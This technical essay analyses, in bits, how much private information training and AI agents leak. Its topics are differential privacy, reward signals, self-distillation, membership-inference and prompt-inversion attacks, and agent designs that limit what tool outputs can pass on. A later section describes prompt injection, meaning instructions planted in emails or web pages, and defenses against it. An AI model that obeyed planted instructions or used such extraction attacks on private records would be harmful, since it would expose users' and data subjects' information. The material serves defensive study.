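A developer who needs to keep tool results in the training text can still get a guarantee from differential privacy. In training, this usually means limiting how far any one example can move the weights and adding random noise to every update. The limit applies to the whole example, including masked text. The guarantee has a parameter, ε, and a smaller ε means more privacy. If replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, the maximal leakage about that example is at most ε log₂ e, or about 1.44ε bits.

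Szep and colleagues used values of ε from 2 to 8, which by this formula allow 2.9 to 11.5 bits per example, ignoring a small probability that the guarantee fails. The upper limit exceeds the 10 bits in one of the lookup tool's records. Deleting the record and keeping only a yes-or-no answer gives a limit of 1 bit without adding noise. Szep and colleagues also note that the guarantee covers individual records, so it is weaker for a person whose details appear in many of them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced memorisation to the level of an untrained model only when the model also lost most of what it had learned.

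An alternative is to penalise a model trained on one half of the data whenever it gives a token much more probability than the model trained on the other half does. This penalty removed most of the memorisation with little loss of accuracy, but it has no formal guarantee.

An adapter with only 13 parameters can't hold more than 208 bits about the tool results, whether the developer deletes, masks or trains on those results. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested such adapters on mathematics problems without tools, so it isn't clear how well such an adapter could teach a model to use a database.

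### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Morris and colleagues argue that the useful information in k attempts at a prompt is at most k × H(R) bits, where R is the reward for one attempt. With a reward of 0 or 1, this is at most k bits. The attempts may run to thousands of tokens, but without the rewards they contain no information about how to do better.

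Their argument is informal, but there is a short proof for the case where the model has no tools and the hidden input is the grader's answer key. The model's first attempts depend only on its starting weights, the prompts and random numbers. The first update depends on those attempts and their rewards, the next attempts depend on the updated weights, and so on. So anyone who knew the starting weights, the prompts and the random numbers could reconstruct the whole training run from the rewards. By the data-processing inequality, the final weights hold no more information about the answer key than the rewards do, which is at most one bit per attempt.

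Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 school mathematics problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set. The rewards from these 90,000 attempts carry at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kB. Each reward carries at most 0.80 bits when the model succeeds 76% of the time, and at most 0.44 bits when it succeeds 91% of the time. Training 13 parameters, which hold 208 bits in total, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, so 208 bits were enough for a large improvement. Training the same 13 parameters on written solutions raised accuracy to only 83%. In a second set of experiments, where the same model started at 88.2%, training 13 parameters raised its accuracy to 91.8%.

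Many rewards carry less than these limits suggest. *ReToolSQL* makes 16 attempts at each question and compares them, so a question on which all 16 earn the same reward contributes nothing. With its 31-billion-parameter model, typically only 1 to 15 of the 192 questions tried at each training step had both correct and incorrect answers. But its full reward is the sum of five yes-or-no parts and two graded ones, so the reward for a single attempt can carry more than one bit.

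Tool results are a second source of information. The model doesn't generate them from its own weights and random numbers, so the training run can no longer be reconstructed from the rewards alone. Deleting the results isn't a simple fix, because *ReToolSQL* has to keep them visible for the agent's later steps to make sense.

Suppose the ten-weight model makes two attempts at the date question for one record, says "yes" once and "no" once, and earns 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong one less likely, and both changes push the weights in the same direction. If "yes" was right, the signs of the weights match the record's digits, and if "no" was right, they match the digits with each one flipped. The two rewards carry at most 2 bits, but the weights now hold at least 9 of the record's 10 bits. If both attempts had earned the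 same reward, the weights wouldn't have changed.

The limit of k bits therefore applies to what the model can learn about the answer key from the rewards. It doesn't limit what a tool-using model may retain from its tool results, although nothing in the reward encourages the model to retain them. Over a whole run, the results can easily contain more information than the rewards. *ReToolSQL* has 6,601 training questions, so 16 attempts at each would total about 106,000. If each attempt returned only one row of 100 bits, the rows would contain up to 10.6 million bits.

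### Stored bits and stated facts

A model may hold information that it can't output as text. The ten-weight model can only output "yes" or "no", so it will never output a record number, but anyone who has the weights can read the number from their signs. In a larger model, the information may be spread over many parameters, and even someone with the weights may have no practical way to extract it.

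Exposure detects some information that doesn't appear in a model's answers. In an email-rewriting experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had seen hidden codes eight times had a median exposure of about 4, which makes the typical code about the 625th most likely of 10,000. The model wouldn't write such a code when asked, but someone who can see its probabilities could rule out most of the alternatives. Even the top-ranked code may not appear in the model's answer, because the reply can start differently. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore report exposure and exact recovery separately.

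Counting every correct name as memorised is the opposite mistake. When Szep and colleagues told their trained model that it was performing a data recovery task, the number of distinct names it wrote that appear in the hospital records rose from 1,334 to 17,725. The same prompt raised the number from 719 to 17,282 for the untrained model, which had presumably never read those private records. Szep and colleagues take the increase in the trained model as a sign that the simpler test underestimates memorisation, but most of it must come from the prompt making both models write a larger number of common names.

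A limit in bits covers all of these cases because it applies to anyone who has the weights, whatever method they use to read them. The protection it gives depends on the size of the secret. A ten-digit phone number is only 33 bits, so a budget of 50,000 bits has room for about 1,500 of them. In the yes-or-no case, each answer may depend only on its own session's record. This rule keeps phone numbers out because it leaves only one bit for each person.

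## Does it matter whether the learner sees the choice or the probabilities behind it?

The limit of one bit per yes-or-no answer holds only if the learner sees nothing but the answer. Many training methods also give the learner the probabilities from which the agent drew its answer. A probability can carry as much information as its digits can encode.

Suppose an agent reads one of the 1,024 records, numbered 0 to 1,023, and says "yes" with a probability of 0.9 plus the record's number divided by 100,000. Record 0 gives 0.90000 and record 1,023 gives 0.91023. The answer itself reveals only about 0.00007 bits, because every record leads to a "yes" about nine times in ten. But anyone who sees the probability to five decimal places can read off the record's number, which is all 10 bits. The agent still has only two possible actions, and only rounding limits the leak:

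| What the observer sees | Leak (bits) |
|---|---|
| the answer | 0.00007 |
| the probability to one decimal place | 0 |
| to two decimal places | 1.0 |
| to three | 3.4 |
| to four | 6.7 |
| to five | 10 |

When the learner sees probabilities, a counting bound still works if one counts the possible probabilities instead of the possible actions. A probability rounded to two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives each token a probability. At 16 bits each, those probabilities carry at most 1.6 million bits, while the one token the model picks carries at most 16.6 bits.

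A learner who sees the probabilities once learns as much as one who asks the same question forever and sees only the answers, because the probabilities show the agent's row of the policy table directly. In this example, distinguishing two neighbouring records from the answers alone would take billions of repetitions.

### Recovering prompts and memorised labels

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Model Inversion* that a hidden input, the prompt, can be recovered from a real language model's next-token probabilities. They trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from these probabilities, and it recovered 27% of prompts exactly from Llama-2 7B. A successor, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025), uses the probabilities from several steps of the answer. Its rate of exact recovery was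 2 to 3.5 times that of earlier methods, and in one test the rate rose from 17% to 60%.

Probabilities can also pass on facts about examples that the learner never saw. A classifier's *soft labels* are the probabilities it gives to every category, rather than the one category it picks. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (2025), Behrens and Zdeborová had a teacher memorise random labels, then trained students on its soft labels for part of the data. The students did better than chance on the rest, in some cases perfectly. The random labels of one part contain 0 bits about the labels of the other. But the teacher's probabilities come from weights that encode all the labels, and enough exact probabilities can narrow down those weights.

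### A teacher that knows more than its student

In *on-policy self-distillation*, developers give a learner these probabilities on purpose. The same language model serves as both student and *privileged teacher*. The student reads a question and writes an answer. The teacher also reads a hidden text, such as a worked solution, and computes the probability of each possible next token at every position in the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

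The method dates from early 2026, and *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review (Robert and Qader, 2026), reports more than 200 works in the field. In the original version, an attempt has at most 1,024 tokens. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, the teacher supplies up to about 154 million probabilities per attempt. A sequence of 1,024 tokens chosen from the same vocabulary can carry at most about 17,600 bits.

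How closely can the student match a teacher that has read something it hasn't? Take one position in the attempt. The visible context C is the question and the attempt so far, and the hidden input X is the solution. The teacher's probabilities are p(a|x,c) and the student's are q(a|c), with no x. A common loss is the average gap between them:

loss = Σₓ p(x|c) Σₐ p(a|x,c) log₂ [p(a|x,c) / q(a|c)].

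Let p(a|c) be the average teacher, which weights the teacher's probabilities by how likely each solution is. Multiplying and dividing by p(a|c) inside the logarithm splits the loss in two:

loss = Σₐ p(a|c) log₂ [p(a|c) / q(a|c)] + Σₓ p(x|c) Σₐ p(a|x,c) log₂ [p(a|x,c) / p(a|c)].

The part with q in it is the student's distance from the average teacher, which falls to zero when the two are equal. The other part is the average gap between the teacher's rows and their own average, which is the mutual information. Averaged over contexts, then,

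loss = distance from the average teacher + I(X;A|C).

The student's probabilities don't appear in I(X;A|C), so no change to the student can reduce it.

Suppose the secret is whether a record is early or late, with equal odds, and the teacher says "yes" with probability 0.9 for early records and 0.1 for late ones. Averaged over both kinds of record, the teacher says "yes" half the time. A student that says "yes" half the time on every record has a loss of 0.53 bits, which is how much an answer that is wrong one time in ten reveals about the secret. A student that says "yes" 90% of the time on every record matches the teacher perfectly on early records but has a loss of 2.54 bits on late ones. Its average loss is 1.27 bits, the sum of the same 0.53 bits and a distance of 0.74 bits from the average teacher.

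The leftover 0.53 bits measure what the teacher's choices would reveal about the secret, not how much information has leaked into the student. The student with the lowest possible loss says "yes" half the time for every record, which reveals nothing. The leftover can also add up to more than the whole secret. If the teacher has a 90/10 preference that depends on the same one-bit secret at each of 200 positions, the leftovers total 106 bits.

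The decomposition also assumes that the secret remains uncertain given the context. In a training set, each question usually comes with one fixed solution, and Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) point out in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* that a capable enough student could infer something about the solution from the question. A student that memorises which questions go with early records can match the teacher's 90/10 split exactly and bring its training loss to zero. It has to store the secret, 1 bit per question, to get below the floor that the decomposition treats as irreducible.

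### Does the leftover explain leakage?

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove the same decomposition in *Self-Distilled RLVR* and use it to explain a failure of self-distillation. Their model's accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps of training and then fell. Its answers also referred more and more often to a "reference solution" that the model couldn't see. In one answer, it finished a calculation, wrote that the reference solution was different, and began to question its own result.

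They also trained a student with a larger teacher that received only the same input as the student. The gap between that teacher and its student shrank steadily, while the gap to the privileged teacher soon stopped shrinking. This fits the theorem, but the two teachers differ in size as well as input. The appendix to *Self-Distilled RLVR* shows that a self-teacher whose weights change along with the student's can also keep the gap from closing.

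The theorem can't explain the leakage by itself, because a term that doesn't depend on the student has no gradient and so doesn't change the weights. Yang and colleagues explain the leakage through individual updates. For the score behind each of the student's probabilities, the gradient is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Once the student in the example says "yes" half the time, every early record pushes "yes" up by 0.4 and every late one pushes it down by 0.4. These pushes average zero, but each depends on the secret. Early in training, the shared pull towards the average teacher outweighs them. Later that pull fades and mostly these pushes remain, and Yang and colleagues argue that they build up into a link between questions and their solutions.

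These pushes largely cancel in weights that respond to every question, because they come in both directions. They can build up in weights that respond to only one question, which get the same push whenever that question comes back. But 100 steps at the reported batch size of 256 would use 25,600 questions, from a training set of about 123,000. If the diagnostic runs used this batch size, most questions came up at most once, so the pushes had little chance to build up.

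### Why did the smallest target leak most?

Yang and colleagues then trained one student on the teacher's full probabilities, a second on only the teacher's most likely token, and a third on only the token to which it gave the highest probability itself, weighted by how much the teacher favoured that token. Over 100 steps, references to the unseen solution increased for all three students, most for the one trained on the teacher's top token and least for the one trained on its own.

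This is the opposite of what counting bits would suggest, because the top token can be computed from the full probabilities and so, by the data-processing inequality, can't contain more information about the solution. Yang and colleagues explain the result partly by "leakage bandwidth", the number of token positions at which the solution influences the update. This number is largest for the full probabilities, so they add that the top token delivers the information in the most concentrated form.

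Cutting the 90/10 teacher's probabilities to the top token turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 1 and 0. An observer who sees the target learns the whole 1-bit secret either way, but the leftover loss rises from 0.53 bits to 1, and the gradient on the student's score rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Neither increase violates the data-processing inequality, which limits only what an observer can infer from the target.

Keeping only the teacher's top token can also hide the secret. If the teacher says "yes" with probability 0.9 for early records and 0.6 for late ones, its top token is always "yes", so only the full probabilities reveal the secret. Whether keeping only the top token helps or hurts therefore depends on how often the hidden text changes which token is most likely.

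A simpler explanation may be how Yang and colleagues measured leakage. Their score counts appeals to a reference solution, even if those appeals reveal nothing about what the solution says. Suppose the teacher begins a sentence with "The reference solution" 60% of the time, whichever solution it has read. The average teacher then does the same, so the ideal student also writes the phrase 60% of the time, which reveals 0 bits about the solution. A student trained on the teacher's top token learns to write it every time, while a student trained only on its own most probable tokens would rarely encounter it. This gives the order that Yang and colleagues observed, without any leak in the sense of mutual information.

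They acknowledge this kind of copying in their appendix, where they note that a teacher that tends to write "according to the hint" will pass on the phrase even if it adds nothing to the reasoning. A measurement in bits would have to compare the student's claims about the unseen solution with the solution's actual content, and check whether they match more often than for solutions left out of training.

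### Two attempts at a remedy

The remedy in *Self-Distilled RLVR* is to use a grader to decide whether to make an attempt more or less likely, and to use the teacher only to adjust how much each token counts. The method averaged 56.2% over five benchmarks, compared with 52.5% for self-distillation and 53.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues call it leakage-free because the hidden text can't affect the direction of an update.

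That is true for each token taken alone but not for the whole update. If two tokens each push a different weight by 1, and the teacher scales those pushes by 1.1 and 0.9, the combined update changes direction. Each token also has its own scale factor, a real number that depends on the hidden text, so the factors can carry far more information than a yes or a no. In practice their influence was small. With the reported settings, they stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 at the start of training, and the teacher had no influence after step 50.

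*DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the teacher as a target but weakens it wherever it disagrees strongly with the student. The method raises each set of probabilities to a power, multiplies the two sets together, and rescales the result. With both powers set to one half, a 90/10 teacher and a 50/50 student give a target of 75/25, which lowers the leftover from 0.53 bits to 0.19. The targets for early and late records still differ, so an observer who sees the exact probabilities can tell the records apart.

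### How much does the hidden solution add?

If the student can't copy whatever depends on the solution, it matters how much of the teacher's advantage depends on it. Hossain and colleagues tested this by cutting off students' attempts partway and having the same model finish them, given different texts to read. The table shows how often models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters reached the right answer.

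| Text available | Failed attempts, 1.7B | Failed attempts, 4B | Successful attempts, 1.7B | Successful attempts, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full solution | 77% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| another problem's solution | 32% | 37% | 91% | 93% |
| empty solution | 37% | 41% | 94% | 96% |
| question only (the student) | 37% | 50% | 95% | 97% |

The solution helps mainly with attempts that were going wrong. For the smaller model, it raises the success rate on those attempts from 37% to 77% but adds only four percentage points on attempts that had already succeeded. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the teacher is most useful where the student is least able to imitate it.

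They also report that the advantage on failed attempts shrinks from 40 points to 17 in the larger model. Part of that drop comes from the teacher's prompt, because the larger model does worse with an empty solution than with no solution section. The real solution still adds 26 points over the empty one.

Less than a third of the gap between teacher and student comes from the solution's content, and only that share can reveal which solution the teacher was given. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Hossain and colleagues attribute 30% of the gap to content, 55% to a formatting template that switches on the teacher's thinking mode, and 15% to the instructions around the solution. In the larger model, content accounts for 17%.

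The paper's own method trains only on attempts that reached the right answer, and the teacher reads another of the student's attempts instead of a written solution. It improved on the untrained models by 3.2 to 3.8 points at three model sizes, while the gain from ordinary self-distillation fell from 3.05 points in the smallest model to 0.14 in the largest. No written solution enters the training, so none can leak, but the grader's verdicts still carry up to one bit per attempt about the answer key.

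Two other studies varied the text that the teacher reads. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) wrote six versions of the hidden text, all with the same answer, for each of 5,319 mathematics problems. They also tested a teacher that read no hidden text. With Qwen3-1.7B, even this teacher raised the student's accuracy by 1.8 points, because it ran in thinking mode while the student answered directly.

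The result was 1.7 points with a teacher that had the wrong answer, 2.4 with one that had only the right answer, and also 2.4 with one that had a complete trace of nearly 5,000 tokens. A teacher with a polished solution led to 3.1 points, but its advantage over a teacher with no text wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared full solutions with hints that name a strategy, describe the problem in general terms, or give only its category. The best hints beat the full solution by 1.4 points in a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.6 in an 8-billion one, although they averaged between 18 and 39 tokens and the solutions averaged 657. In the smallest model, the full solution did better. The full solution also changed the teacher's probabilities most at every model size, so a large gap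 between teacher and student doesn't indicate good teaching.

These margins are small for such tests. Robert and Qader note that AIME, one of the competitions that Tian and colleagues used, has 30 questions a year, so each question is worth more than three points. Averaging over repeated samples reduces the noise but doesn't add questions. Still, neither study supports the idea that a teacher must read the whole solution. A hint that gives one of 32 equally likely categories contains 5 bits, so no student can learn more than 5 bits about the solution from it, however many exact probabilities the teacher supplies.

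### Can an outsider tell which records the teacher read?

*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) measured a different kind of leak. The attacker already has a question and its reference answer, and wants to know whether a developer used them in training. The fact that they were used can itself be sensitive, for example if the record is a patient's case with a doctor's confidential notes.

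The experiments tested 15 students trained on mathematics, medical questions or programming, with a separate teacher that read the reference answers. Each student had 1,024 candidate records, half of them used in training. The attack has the student write eight new attempts, then looks for tokens to which the student assigns a higher probability than do any of eight comparison models trained without the candidates. Such tokens are rare, making up about 7% of tokens in one of the mathematics tests.

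The attack gave a training record a higher score than an unused one 87.5% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. The best existing attack on each student averaged 61.4%. The obvious test, checking the probability the student assigns to the reference answer, scored only 51.6% on the mathematics student. On that student, the new attack identified 41.8% of the training records at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused ones. Half the candidates were training records, so each result at that threshold provides an average of about 0.22 bits about whether the developer used the record.

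Hiding the student's probabilities weakened the attack but didn't stop it. Lu and colleagues adapted the attack to a student that returns only text. They gave the student the beginnings of attempts and checked whether its next token matched the one in the attempt. The average score fell from 87.5% to about 75%. Many individual choices can substitute for a probability, as repeated answers do for the agent with 1,024 records.

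These results don't show how much information the student holds about the reference answers, because the attacker has to supply the answer and the question alone may leave a trace. The attack on the mathematics student scored 91.6% when it generated its new attempts with the reference answer, and still scored 88.0% without it. At every stage of training, a student taught by a frozen copy of itself leaked less than one taught by a larger teacher.

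Training a small adapter with differential privacy reduced the attack's success to chance. It also cut the gain in mathematics from 5 points to 1.7 and nearly eliminated the gain on medical questions.

### What causes the decline?

Robert and Qader doubt that collapse, their term for a narrowing of the reasoning paths a model can produce, has a single cause. In one experiment they cite, self-distillation raised the success rate of a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, while the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. Some causes also affect methods with no privileged teacher. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce variety as it makes successful answers more likely, and models trained repeatedly on their own output lose rare answers first.

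Lost deliberation is the cause they consider specific to privileged teachers. A teacher that has read the answer has no reason to write "wait" or "maybe", so the student learns not to write them either, although it still needs to check its work. They trace this to *pointwise mutual information*, the logarithm of the factor by which the hidden text raises or lowers a token's probability. This resembles leakage because the average of these terms is the mutual information when the factor is measured against the average teacher.

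But deliberation can disappear without leaking anything about the solution. Suppose the model writes "wait" at 20% of the possible places when it hasn't read a solution and at 5% when it has, whichever solution it read. The lower rate reveals that the model has read a solution, but not which one. The teacher's rate averaged over solutions is also 5%, so the student can copy it exactly, and the theorem about what no student can remove doesn't apply.

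Robert and Qader say that no one has yet tested whether pointwise mutual information predicts which hidden texts cause collapse. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence against lost deliberation as the main cause of collapse. In Qwen3-1.7B, every version of the hidden text made words such as "wait" and "check" less likely, both in the set-up where training helped and in the one where it did harm. When they relaxed the loss on those words, the student used them about as often as before. Training went from helping to harming when they replaced the student's short, direct attempts with long ones written in thinking mode, while keeping the problems and hidden texts the same.

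The clearest evidence against leakage as a general explanation comes from tests on another model, SmolLM3-3B. By step 100, its accuracy had fallen below that of the untrained model even when the teacher had no hidden text, and it fell less when the teacher had a complete trace. Leakage can't explain the decline without hidden text, because there was nothing to leak.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that a cap in the loss may be one reason students drift away from their teachers late in training. The usual version of the loss limits how much any one token can contribute, so that a few tokens don't dominate. They prove that when a token reaches this cap, the push towards the teacher disappears and a small push in the opposite direction remains. The cap affected about 30% of tokens in their models.

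## How little can an action reveal and still be useful?

An agent that gives the same answer whatever it reads reveals nothing about the record, but it is no more useful than an agent that never read it. Any gain in usefulness therefore requires some leakage, and one can calculate the minimum.

Hold the context fixed and let r(x,a) be the probability that action a succeeds when the hidden input is x. Compare the agent with a blind copy that takes each action as often as the agent does but ignores the record, drawing from the average row p(a). The copy can't do better than the best single action chosen without the record. If reading raises the success rate by g over that best blind action, the agent beats the copy by at least g:

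Σₓ Σₐ p(x) [p(a|x) − p(a)] r(x,a) ≥ g.

Because r lies between 0 and 1, the left side can't exceed the total variation distance between the agent's pairing of records and actions, p(x)p(a|x), and the copy's, p(x)p(a). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two pairings give to any event. Mutual information measures the gap between the same two pairings in another way, as their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a definition that *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) sets beside the usual one. Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures. It states that the divergence, in nats, is at least twice the square of the distance. A nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, so

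I(X;A|C) ≥ 2g²/ln 2 bits.

If g varies from question to question, the bound also holds for the average gain, because the average of g² is at least the square of the average of g.

Suppose a blind guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time and the agent is right 90% of the time. Then g is 0.4 and the action must reveal at least 0.46 bits. The date-reading agent that errs one time in ten reveals 0.53 bits, so the bound is fairly close here. It is loose for harder tasks, because 2g²/ln 2 can never exceed 2.89 bits.

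A sharper version compares only how often the agent and the copy succeed. If the agent succeeds with probability s and the best blind action with probability b, the data-processing inequality gives

I(X;A|C) ≥ s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂[(1 − s)/(1 − b)].

For raising the success rate from 50% to 90%, the formula gives a minimum of 0.53 bits, exactly what the date-reading agent leaks. But the minimum it gives can still be too low. If 99% of records are early, the formula gives 0.0145 bits for raising the success rate from 99% to 100%, while an agent that is always right reveals the whole date, which is 0.08 bits.

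### The exact minimum

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed for compressing data, gives the exact minimum an action must reveal to be useful. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the rate-distortion function as the fewest bits about X that one must keep, on average, to hold the expected loss below a chosen level. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) applies this function to decisions, where it gives the least information a decision-maker must gather to choose a satisfactory action.

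For the lookup tool, let the loss be the probability ε of a wrong answer. With a fair yes-or-no question, the minimum is 1 − h(ε), where h is the binary entropy. If the agent has to name the right record among K equally likely ones, the minimum is

log₂ K − h(ε) − ε log₂(K − 1).

This bound is the unrounded form of Fano's inequality, with the agent's action treated as a guess at the record. For 1,024 records, the action must reveal at least 10 bits about the record if the agent makes no errors, 8.5 bits if the error rate is 10%, and 4.0 bits if it is 50%.

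Two agents with the same error rate can leak different amounts of information. The date-reading agent reaches the minimum of 0.53 bits because it errs at random and equally often in both directions. An agent that is always right about early records and wrong about a fifth of the late ones also succeeds 90% of the time, but leaks 0.61 bits. An agent that always misreads the same tenth of the records in each period leaks a full bit, because the record fully determines its answer.

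Declining to answer also reveals more than guessing. An agent that declines at random 10% of the time and otherwise names the right record leaks 9 bits. If it named a random wrong record instead of declining, it would leak 8.5 bits, because an observer couldn't be sure that a named record was the right one. Most users would still prefer the agent that declines.

### Required and incidental leakage

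Let T be the part of the hidden input that the task asks about, such as whether the record dates from before 1950. The chain rule then splits the leak:

I(X;A|C) = I(T;A|C) + I(X;A|T,C).

The first term measures what the action reveals about the answer to the question. The second measures incidental leakage, which can occur through the wording, the order of a list, the length of a reply or the choice of which records to misread. A reliable agent with eight ways in total of writing "yes" or "no" can leak 3 bits, of which the task requires 1. Incidental leakage is zero when the agent behaves identically for all records with the same T.

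Sometimes all the leakage is incidental to the answer. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants in which a small model on the user's device reads a private document and a larger model in the cloud gets the question but not the document. In one common design, the small model drafts the next few words and the large one accepts or rejects them. If the user asks whether a $5,000 transfer is possible, the small model might draft a reply that quotes the balance of $12,480. The cloud model rejects the draft and answers that it depends on the balance. That answer reveals nothing about the balance, but the cloud has already received it in the draft. In a test with planted six-digit codes, the full code reached the cloud this way in 5 of 48 sessions and never appeared in an answer.

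Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, describe an agent that knows why its user is busy and has to help a coordinator find a meeting time. Deleting the word "medical" may not hide the reason, because the pattern of free hours can reveal it. The coordinator needs only one time that works. In the paper's method, a developer lists possible messages, from a full explanation to a short receipt, and the system sends the least risky one that still lets the recipient do its job.

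The test covered 600 runs of tasks involving several agents. When the agents shared freely, their internal messages raised the accuracy of the best of five attackers by 32.6 percentage points over what the public result alone allowed. With the method, the gain was 3.5 points. Task success rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, so most of what the agents had been sharing didn't help. Allowing only short receipts also held the gain to 3.5 points, which suggests that the limited form of the messages accounted for most of the reduction. Other attackers might still extract more.

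Limiting what an action reveals lowers task success when the task needs private evidence. In 400 such cases, the share that exposed forbidden information fell from 58.4% to 4.2%, but task success fell from 86.5% to 68.4%. Passing difficult cases to a trusted broker, which did the private computation and returned only a receipt, raised success to 80.4%. This works only if everyone is willing to trust the broker with the secret.

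Operators can often remove incidental leakage without making the answer less accurate:

| What varies with the record | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| wording | one fixed phrase for each answer | no room for qualifications |
| order of a list | alphabetical order | users can't see which item is best |
| length | padding to a fixed length | long answers have to be cut |
| timing | release at fixed times | every answer is as slow as the slowest |

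If users need the ranking or the qualification, it belongs in T, and removing it makes the answer less useful.

### Agents that may return only a few values

Several agent designs from 2025 and 2026 keep raw tool results from the model that takes actions. A second model, which can't act, reads each result and returns a value from a limited set. The main purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the agent in a web page or an email. If the second model can return one of n values, the counting bound still applies, and the hidden text can pass at most log₂ n bits to the agent, whether as information or as influence.

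*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) labels each value with its type and ranks types by how much information they can carry. A security rule may accept a yes or no drawn from an untrusted email because the email's influence "is limited to 1 bit". In one example, an agent checks three emails for a meeting request and creates a calendar event if it finds one. The planning model receives only a yes or no about whether there is a request.

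The 1-bit limit applies only to the planner. The reader also extracts the event details, which go into the calendar without passing through the planner, so anyone who can see the calendar can see them. Costa and colleagues control that flow with separate labels that specify who may read each piece of data. They acknowledge that someone who sees the order of the tool calls may still infer something from it.

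Tasks also differ in whether the planner needs to see any data. To forward the top three emails to a colleague, the planner can make the same calls whatever the emails contain, so the task requires no leakage to the planner. A task is *data dependent* if no single sequence of calls and final response works for all data. In the AgentDojo benchmark, 5% of office tasks were data dependent, compared with about 43% of banking and Slack tasks.

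Hiding data substantially reduced the share of tasks completed. An ordinary agent without security checks completed between 70% and 99% of tasks in the benchmark's four settings, and one that never saw untrusted results completed between 38% and 57%. The full system, with a separate reader and security checks, completed between 41% and 59%. These figures don't show how a 1-bit limit affects task completion, because Costa and colleagues didn't enforce restricted formats in the evaluation. Part of the reduction came from the model's mistakes in handling hidden values. With a stronger model, the full system's success on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

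In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a reader that answers a question about a bug report with "yes", "no" or "unclear". A crash, a missed deadline or any other reply counts as "unclear". They put the limit on what the answers can reveal at log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits per call, provided that the timing reveals nothing more. Ten calls could therefore reveal up to 15.8 bits.

The design by Eisenach and colleagues also restricts what information can leave the system. An agent that can read private source code has no internet access, so it sends questions to a second agent, which can search the internet but can't read the code. If every message has a fixed length of k bytes, one message reveals at most 8k bits about the code, however many searches the second agent makes. The length has to be fixed because a varying length would also carry information. Their sample question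 about gradient methods has 49 characters, which allows at most 392 bits at one byte per character. They say their system doesn't yet enforce such a budget.

Restricting a value to a type limits how much it can reveal only if the type has few possible values. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) allows true-or-false values, multiple choice and integers of any size, and one such integer can encode a whole document. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) requires a minimum and maximum for every number. It also allows dates, and a date in any four-digit year can carry up to 21.8 bits. It allows free text only if the user approves each answer.

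In *AgentSys* (2026), the main agent has to name the fields and types it expects before it sees any tool output. Otherwise its choice of format could depend on the hidden text and reveal more about it. But the fields may contain ordinary text, which has so many possible values that counting them gives no useful limit on how much the fields reveal.

### Noise and differential privacy

Choosing at random among spellings of the same answer removes incidental leakage without affecting accuracy. Adding noise to the answer itself also reduces leakage but makes the answer less accurate, with the first errors reducing leakage the most.

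Differential privacy, which developers use to limit what training reveals about one example, can also set how much noise an agent adds to its answers. Applied to a policy whose hidden input is a single record, it requires that the entries in each column of the policy table differ by a factor of at most e^ε. (This ε is the privacy parameter, not the error rate above.)

This limits min-entropy leakage. As before, m(a) is the largest entry in column a. The other K − 1 entries are each at least m(a)/e^ε, so the column adds up to at least m(a) × [1 + (K − 1)/e^ε]. All the columns together add up to K, because each of the K rows adds up to 1. Hence

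Σₐ m(a) ≤ K e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1).

The logarithm of the left side is the maximal leakage, which is the largest min-entropy leakage under any prior. For large K the limit approaches 1.44ε bits, the simpler bound for training with differential privacy. If all records are equally likely, nobody can name the right one with a probability above e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1), and that includes the agent itself:

| ε | Best accuracy, early or late | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Best accuracy, naming one of 1,024 records | Min-entropy leakage (bits) |
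|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.07 | 0.11% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.55 | 0.27% | 1.44 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.85 | 0.87% | 3.16 |
| 9.13 | 99.99% | 1.00 | 90% | 9.85 |

An agent can give a fairly useful yes-or-no answer at an ε of 1 or 2, but it can't reliably name a record until ε is so large that it guarantees little privacy.

The differential privacy guarantee covers every action, however rare. An agent that says "no" for only one record doesn't satisfy it for any ε, because "no" is certain for that record and impossible for the others.

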